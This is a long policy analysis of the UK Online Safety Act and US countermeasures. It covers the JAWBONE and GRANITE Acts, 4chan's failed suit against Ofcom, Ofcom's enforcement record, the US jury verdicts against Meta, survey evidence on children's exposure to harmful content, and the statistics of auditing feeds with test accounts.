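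Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, together introduced the JAWBONE Act in June 2026. The bill would let individuals, broadcasters and platforms sue federal agencies and their staff for coercing companies over lawful speech. According to a summary quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan bill targets government censorship threats* (2026), courts now ask whether coercion succeeded, not whether officials attempted it. The bill would cover attempts and create a public database of officials' communications with platforms about content. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 10 on 16 September, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026), but it is not yet law.

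The bill would help platforms more than their users. Standing is a constitutional requirement that Congress can't abolish, so a user would still have to show that the pressure had harmed her. A company that receives a threat can produce the letter as evidence. The database would make it easier for users to show harm, particularly if platforms also had to publish changes to their rankings.

The bill probably wouldn't have helped NewsGuard. The company is neither a platform nor a broadcaster, and the bill exempts communications that are part of an investigation under federal law. Some exemption is necessary, because the FTC has to be able to write to suspected fraudsters. But an official who wants to apply pressure could open an investigation to qualify for the exemption. The government would have to prove that the exemption applied, which is some protection.

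### When the Online Safety Act covers a foreign site

American politicians also object to pressure from foreign regulators, and Ofcom is one of their main targets. Taylor Wessing's *4chan and Kiwifarms plead the First, the Fourth and the Fifth Amendments* (2025) explains that the Online Safety Act has no country-of-origin rule, so a company can't escape it by having no office in Britain. A service that hosts users' posts is covered if it has any one of these links:

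- It has a significant number of users in the UK.
- The UK is one of its target markets.
- People in the UK can use it, and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

The Act doesn't specify how many users are "significant". Smith notes that the government once estimated the Act would cover 100,000 providers worldwide, about three quarters of them abroad. Their duties cover only how the service works in the UK or affects people there, so Ofcom can't require an American site to hide a post from Americans.

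### 4chan's suit in Washington

4chan is an American message board where people post anonymously, often offensively. It told advertisers that it had over 20 million visitors a month and that more than 7% of its users, or about 1.4 million people, were British. Ofcom relied on those figures, as Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026) reports. In April 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its written assessment of the risk of illegal content, and later for its worldwide revenue. 4chan supplied neither, and in October Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus daily penalties that reached £6,000.

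By then 4chan had sued in federal court in Washington, together with Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members track and often mock other internet users. According to Inside Global Tech's *4chan and Kiwi Farms Ask Federal US Court to Declare Unenforceability* (2025), they asked the court to declare the Act unenforceable against them. They argued that Ofcom's demands violated their right to free speech and their protections against unreasonable searches and self-incrimination. They also said that Ofcom should have served its notices through a treaty between the two countries, not by email.

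Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 without deciding any of this. American law generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from lawsuits, except over commercial activity. Contreras held that Ofcom was acting as a regulator, not a business, according to Curcio (2026), in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*. He added that Congress could change the immunity rule.

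Contreras's other remarks favoured 4chan. Ofcom had by then imposed a further £520,000 in penalties, and 4chan has no assets abroad, so Ofcom would probably have to ask an American court to collect. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and Contreras cited a 1995 case in which a Washington court declined to enforce a British libel judgment. He also noted that American courts need not enforce foreign penalties, regardless of the First Amendment.

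Preston Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, treats the case as over for practical purposes. His *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026) quotes Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, telling MPs in October that if foreign courts get in the way, Ofcom will at some point have to accept that it can't recover the money.

In *The Ofcom Files* (2025), Byrne also accuses Ofcom of inconsistency for calling American law irrelevant to its decision to fine 4chan and then claiming immunity under American law. This objection seems weak because Ofcom was a defendant in an American court, where American law applies, and 4chan could equally have relied on British law by appealing in Britain.

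Large companies fight Ofcom in Britain because they have staff and revenue there. Meta, X and TikTok challenged its demands for data on their content moderation and lost in autumn 2026. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that the court found they had not shown that the requests were disproportionately burdensome.

### Washington's objections and London's replies

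Vice-President JD Vance complained in February 2025, with Prime Minister Keir Starmer beside him, that British speech rules affected American companies and citizens. Starmer replied that Britain did not want to reach across to US citizens and did not do so. In May the State Department announced that it would deny visas to foreign officials who censor Americans. In August, Ferguson warned technology companies that censoring Americans to satisfy foreign laws, including the Online Safety Act, might break US consumer law.

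In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, none of them from Ofcom. The two Britons were Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, which was already fighting the FTC's demand for its records. The British government said that every country sets its own visa rules, but that it supported organisations working to keep the most harmful content off the internet. The visa bans are hard to reconcile with American complaints about coercion, since they penalise people partly for publishing research and ratings.

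Starmer was right about what the Act requires, since companies may apply British rules to British users alone. X did roughly this with its age checks. But a small site may be unable to run a separate version for British users, and its owner may apply the stricter rules to everyone or block British users. Byrne says that Ofcom has sent demands to around 200 American platforms and that only four, all his clients, refused. He is not neutral, but if the figures are roughly right, most of the platforms complied or at least replied without an order from an American court.

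Congress has a precedent in the SPEECH Act, which since 2010 has stopped American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards. The GRANITE Act would extend this protection to demands from foreign regulators. The R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026) explains that no federal or state court could enforce a fine, order or demand based on a foreign censorship law. Alexandersson's *GRANITE ACT* (2026) adds that Americans could sue the regulator for a declaration that its demand is unenforceable in the United States, but not for damages. Under this bill, 4chan's suit would probably have survived the immunity defence.

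Alexandersson, a Swedish critic of internet regulation, thinks the bill would do little for big platforms, because regulators could still reach their European subsidiaries and assets. For a site like 4chan, it would mostly confirm what Contreras has already suggested.

Removing a regulator's immunity could also invite retaliation. If Parliament passed a similar law, the Global Disinformation Index could sue the FTC in London for demanding its records, and American officials would presumably object.

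The House and Senate versions of the GRANITE Act were both pending on 18 November, when Inserra (2026) argued for the bill in *The GRANITE Act* on the Cato Institute's blog. In a post quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026), Byrne argues that a rival House bill, the HOMEFRONT Act, would also remove foreign regulators' immunity. Both bills, like the other pending federal bills, will lapse if this Congress ends without passing them. Byrne (2026) counted shield bills in three state legislatures by February. He also reported that the State Department was launching software to help people get round foreign blocks.

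### A forum with a few British readers

Suppose a volunteer in Montana runs a hunting forum with 50,000 monthly users, 1,500 of them in Britain. Its posts about rifles are lawful in the United States. Ofcom emails him to ask for his assessment of the risk of illegal content on the forum, and he deletes the email.

| Link with the UK | 4chan | The hunting forum |
|---|---|---|
| Significant number of users | About 1.4 million | 1,500, which may be too few |
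| Target market | Yes, it sells advertisers access to British users | No |
| Material risk of significant harm | Ofcom could argue so | Depends on the posts |

The forum may not be covered, but Ofcom can still demand information to decide whether to use its powers. If the forum is covered, ignoring the demand is an offence under British law, and Ofcom could fine the owner as it fined 4chan. In the United States, he can probably ignore the email. TheBlaze's *The UK wants to enforce its censorship laws in the US*, an opinion piece, argues that emailed demands from European regulators are not legally binding there. Even a properly served fine would face the obstacles that Contreras described. The owner would be at more serious risk if he travelled to Britain or kept money there.

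Ofcom could still ask a British court to make internet providers block 4chan. Byrne accepts that Britain has the right to block the site for its own people, and insists only that his client needn't help. The two sides disagree less than their language suggests, since both accept that Britain controls access from Britain. Their dispute is over whether an American site must do Ofcom's paperwork.

Blocking the forum would barely affect its American owner, but 1,500 British hunters would lose access because he didn't answer an email. They have rights under Article 10, so a judge would have to ask whether the block was proportionate to the risk of harm. If the posts are about deer, the block plainly isn't proportionate, and Ofcom should leave the forum alone. If members were using it to sell illegal guns to people in Britain, a block would be easy to justify, and the missing assessment would hardly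 matter.

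## Enforcement and how anyone would know it worked

Ofcom will probably never collect its fines from 4chan, but the companies that run most British children's feeds have staff and revenue in Britain, so they have to deal with the regulator. American states mostly have to persuade a judge or a jury. Both approaches have now produced results, but counting fines and verdicts is much easier than finding out whether feeds have improved.

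### Ofcom's record

Ofcom first writes a code, then asks companies for information, investigates those it suspects of a breach, and fines them or accepts a promise to change. Its chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that enforcement had to wait for the codes because until then there was nothing to measure companies against (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026).

Ofcom's enforcement has worked best on pornography sites. By the end of January 2026, 77 of the top 100 pornography services had age checks and another 7 had blocked British users, according to Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026). In September Ofcom (2026) fined one provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information. The site introduced checks at about the same time. The fines total about 4% of the £18 million maximum that Ofcom can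 impose on even a small company. Later that month Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into Aylo, which runs Pornhub.

These cases are fairly simple, because anyone can visit a site and see whether it asks for proof of age. Feeds are harder to check. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* counts over 69 million completed age checks on 32 services between July and December 2025, but a child who goes through one may still get a bad feed.

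Ofcom accepted promises from X after campaign groups sent it evidence that illegal hate and terrorist posts were staying up on the largest platforms. In May 2026, Ofcom (2026) announced that X would review such posts within 24 hours of a user's report on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours, with both figures calculated over three months. X also promised to block British access to reported accounts that it finds are run for banned terrorist organisations. X must send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year, and Ofcom (2026) announced in October that it had received the first report.

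X can meet both targets while leaving some reported posts unreviewed for more than four days. Suppose users report 1,000 posts, and X reviews 850 of them 10 hours after they are reported and the other 150 after 100 hours. The average is 23.5 hours and 85% of the reviews are on time, so X meets both targets. The targets also don't cover accuracy. A moderator could easily meet them by removing every reported post on sight or by rejecting every report. Ofcom could discourage both by also asking X how many of these decisions it later reversed.

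Ofcom's dispute with TikTok and YouTube is about recommender systems. In March 2026 Ofcom publicly demanded that the platforms children use most make their feeds safer, enforce their minimum ages, tackle grooming and test their products rigorously, and that they explain by the end of April how they would do so. *Protecting children online*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, says Meta pledged to extend some of its controls on sensitive content. *Some big tech ‘still failing to take action on children’s safety’*, from STV News, reports that TikTok and YouTube offered no significant changes and maintained that their feeds were already safe for children. Ofcom then promised to drive change "by all means necessary", including enforcement.

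Ofcom's figures support its case against TikTok better than its case against YouTube. Its *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) reports surveys from before and after the children's duties took effect in July 2025. Among children who had seen the most harmful types of content, the share who had seen it on TikTok rose from 35% to 42%, while the share who had seen it on YouTube fell from 32% to 25%. But the duties concern a company's systems, and what children remember seeing over a month is weak evidence of how one company's software works. To prove a breach, Ofcom would probably need tests of that software, run by the company or by Ofcom itself.

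### Verdicts in the United States

American judges have blocked state laws in Florida, Texas, Arkansas, California and Colorado, in whole or in part, often before the laws applied to anyone. This protects people from rules that may be unconstitutional, but a blocked law produces no evidence of whether it would have worked. Minnesota has held off enforcing its disclosure law against NetChoice's members, so nobody knows what the largest platforms would have disclosed or whether users would have cared.

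Attorneys general and private plaintiffs avoid this by suing under older law, such as consumer protection statutes and negligence law. A platform can ask the judge to dismiss the case, but there is no new statute for the court to block.

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, a few weeks after the Online Safety Act became law. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had misled people about how safe its apps were for children, and the penalties came to $375 million. The same month a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child, and awarded her $6 million. The companies said they would appeal, and a higher court could hold that Section 230 or the First Amendment protects the features the jury blamed.

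The New Mexico penalty is several hundred times the size of Ofcom's September fine, but less than Meta's average daily revenue in 2024. The Los Angeles award is also tiny for Meta. If each of the roughly 2,400 similar lawsuits in federal court ended in the same award, though, the total would be $14.4 billion. Most won't, but the risk gives the companies a strong reason to settle.

A jury that awards damages doesn't tell the company which design would have been acceptable, so a company that can't guess what the next jury will blame may restrict teenagers' lawful posts to be safe. Ofcom's codes are clearer because they list measures that count as compliance. Settlements can also be specific. The one that ended a trial against Meta in late August 2026 will bring in a range of protections for under-18s on Facebook and Instagram. Lord Knight, a Labour peer, said at a hearing of the Lords Communications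 and Digital Committee the following week that it seemed to go further than British law. However, users have no part in negotiating settlements that may limit what they can post or see, whereas anyone can respond to an Ofcom consultation.

### What children reported before and after

Ofcom's Children's Online Safety Tracker is the main British evidence on whether the duties have changed anything. Ofcom's contractors find parents through online survey panels and question their children with the parents' consent. The survey covers what children have seen online in the previous four weeks. The contractors questioned 1,396 children aged 11 to 17 in spring 2025 and another 1,625 in November and December.

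| Seen in the previous four weeks | Before the duties | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful content on Ofcom's list | 70% | 73% |
| The most harmful types (pornography, suicide, self-harm, eating disorders) | 30% | 31% |
| Bullying content | 58% | 62% |
| Inappropriate content that upset or scared them | 29% | 24% |

According to Ofcom's technical report, *Children's Online Safety Tracker (COST) Wave 2*, two results near 70% must differ by about 3.5 points before the difference is statistically significant. The 3-point rise in the first row could therefore be due to chance. It is still evidence against a large improvement, because a margin of 3.5 points either way puts the true change between a fall of half a point and a rise of 6.5. The changes in the last two rows are large enough to be significant. Ofcom thinks the fall in upsetting content may reflect a decline in the worst posts, but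 warns that children may misremember what they saw and how it made them feel.

The first row is a poor test of the rules on feeds because much of the content it covers is bullying or hateful content, which children often see in comments. The share of exposed children who saw harmful content in comments rose from 14% to 21%, while the share who saw it in their feeds barely changed, from 37% to 35%. The second row is a better test because services must keep that content from children altogether.

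Neither row measures how often children see such content. A child who saw 40 harmful posts in the first period and 4 in the second counts as exposed both times. Ofcom is considering adding a question about repeated exposure to later surveys.

The Molly Rose Foundation, a charity named after a girl who died after seeing large amounts of suicide and self-harm content, ran its own surveys in schools. Its report *Children’s exposure to suicide, self-harm, and eating disorder content on social media* (2026) covers 1,825 pupils aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026. Of these pupils, 34% had seen high-risk posts in the past week, compared with 37% just before the duties took effect, and the difference was not significant. Three of the eight types of post became slightly less common, including posts that show self-harm.

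In a survey that pupils answered in class, away from their parents, 47% of girls and 23% of boys reported seeing high-risk posts. Ofcom, which reaches children through their parents, found little difference between girls and boys except on pornography and body stigma. The two surveys define harmful content differently, but girls may also say less at home. If so, Ofcom's survey understates the problem, though it can still measure change as long as girls hold back to the same degree each time.

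Ofcom's October review, *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), found no significant change in the share of children exposed to such content during the first nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). Internet Matters, an online safety charity, reports some positive change but continuing harm.

### Why so little changed

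The Press Association headline *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK* (William, 2026) goes further than Ofcom's finding that exposure stayed level. The duties may have done nothing, or they may have prevented a rise. The duties applied to every British child at once, so Ofcom has no unaffected group to compare these children with.

Sir Jeremy Wright, the former culture secretary behind the White Paper, favours the second explanation. He told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that online harms keep multiplying, so a lack of improvement doesn't necessarily mean failure. He may be right, but the surveys can't confirm it. Ofcom could test this by asking the same questions in a country without similar duties. If exposure had risen by ten points there, no change in Britain would look like a success.

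Lorna Woods stressed the delay to the same committee. The codes came in late, and enforcement is only beginning. If delay is the explanation, exposure should start to fall as Ofcom begins to act against feeds. Ofcom plans two surveys every school year, so this should be clear by 2028 at the latest.

Weak age checks may be another reason, because a filter for children's feeds does nothing for a 12-year-old whom the service takes for an adult. According to Ofcom, 51% of children aged 8 to 17 with social media profiles said in January 2026 that a service had asked them to prove their age. Of those, 43% had met a stronger check than typing in a birthday, such as a face scan. That is only about 22% of the children with profiles, up from about 10% in July 2025. The real figure is higher because some services estimate ages in the background, which children wouldn't notice.

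Campaigners blame Ofcom. The Molly Rose Foundation calls the regulator's approach weak and unambitious, and wants ministers to restrict personalised feeds unless companies meet strict safety conditions. About six in ten pupils who saw potentially harmful posts saw them in feeds of suggested content. Feeds are therefore the obvious place to intervene, but restricting them may not work, because children may still find such posts in other ways. California has been able to enforce its limits on personalised feeds for teenagers since August 2026, so a survey of teenagers there would help British ministers more than further debate.

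### Accounts that pose as children

Ofcom has begun checking what social media and video services recommend to children without relying on children's memories. Its *Transparency notice* (2026) explains that from summer 2026 its researchers would set up accounts for fictional users aged 13 to 17 and record the recommendations. The researchers use Ofcom's own devices and don't need the company's help, whereas the tests that Ofcom can order a company to run take place on the company's own system.

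New Mexico's investigators had also used accounts posing as children. One such account is enough to prove that a service can show a child a harmful post, which may be sufficient for a lawsuit, but proving that harmful posts have become rarer takes many more accounts.

Suppose 2% of the posts recommended to test accounts are harmful, and Ofcom wants to know whether a new rule has cut this to 1%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real change, and accept a 5% chance of seeing one that isn't there. The standard formula gives the number of posts to check before the rule and again after it:

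n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. The middle bracket reflects how much the counts would vary by chance, and the last bracket is the change Ofcom hopes to detect.

The formula assumes each post is independent of the others, but posts recommended to the same account aren't. If the software classifies an account as liking sad videos, it will recommend more of them. The correlation between posts in the same account measures this, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are all alike. With a correlation of 0.05 and 100 posts per account, Ofcom needs 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95 times as many posts, or about 13,800 from 138 accounts.

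| Posts per account | Posts needed each time | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| 20 | 4,500 | 226 |
| 100 | 13,800 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 118,000 | 118 |

Recording ten times as many posts from each account saves only 20 accounts, and recording even more would not bring the number below about 116. A tester with a handful of accounts will therefore learn little about change, however many posts they record. These figures are for one service. Rarer content requires far more accounts, and detecting a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% would take about 1,400.

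Surveys in schools have the same problem. The Molly Rose Foundation surveyed 1,825 pupils from 21 schools, about 87 from each. If the answers of pupils at the same school had a correlation of 0.02, the survey would be about as precise as one of 670 pupils chosen independently. If the foundation's 2025 survey was similar, it would probably have missed any fall of less than about five points.

Test accounts also lack the friends and history of a real child's account, so what they see depends heavily on how the researchers use them. Scrolling past everything will produce a mild feed, and lingering on sad videos will produce a worse one. Using the same script each time makes the comparison fair, but the percentage still won't match what real children see. A company might also recognise the accounts and show them cleaner feeds, much as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions when they detected a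 test. Ofcom can reduce that risk by comparing its results with data it demands from the company.

These audits count the harmful posts that get through a filter but not the harmless ones it removes, which is their most important gap for free expression. A service that showed teenagers only cartoons could get a perfect score. Ofcom could have some accounts look for posts about recovering from an eating disorder, or news from Gaza, and count how many they find. If harmful posts and recovery posts both fell by half, the filter would probably just be removing more of everything.

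### Is Ofcom too slow?

Cheshire told MPs that before he took the job he had often heard that Ofcom was "slow or legalistic". Dame Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, wants Ofcom to impose some big fines and get ahead of new harms. In *Implementation and enforcement of the Online Safety Act*, Kendall (2025) also wrote to Ofcom as technology secretary about the pace of its timetable for the extra duties on categorised services, while accepting that the regime needs to be robust.

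Ofcom's capacity is part of the explanation. It has about 450 people working on online safety, roughly one for every 220 of the 100,000 providers the government expected the Act to cover. Cheshire said Meta alone had sued three times, and in October Ofcom had two lawyers in court against 50 from Meta, TikTok and X. He is asking for more resources, particularly for the ban on social media for under-16s.

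Ofcom also gives a legal reason for taking so long. It has to consult on its policies, base decisions on robust evidence, respect human rights law and hear from companies before ruling against them. Smith agrees. He argues that a law requiring a regulator to write and consult on dozens of documents was always likely to take years, and that a regulator with so much discretion needs these safeguards. He thinks the Act rests on defective foundations, so he has little reason to make excuses for Ofcom.

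Smith is right about the codes. The Ninth Circuit found several terms in California's design code too vague, which shows what can happen when a state skips the detail. A code that takes Ofcom an extra six months but survives a legal challenge will protect more children than one a court throws out.

His argument doesn't excuse every delay, though. De Souza, the Children's Commissioner, says Ofcom refused to show her companies' risk assessments and told her it would try to stop her if she used her statutory powers to get them. Companies may fairly claim that parts of the assessments are confidential. But letting her read them would restrict nobody's speech, and without them she can't tell whether companies have changed their systems or only their paperwork.

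The delay has also weakened the protections for speech. Companies had been filtering children's feeds for almost a year before Ofcom designated the first services that must assess how their filters affect free expression.
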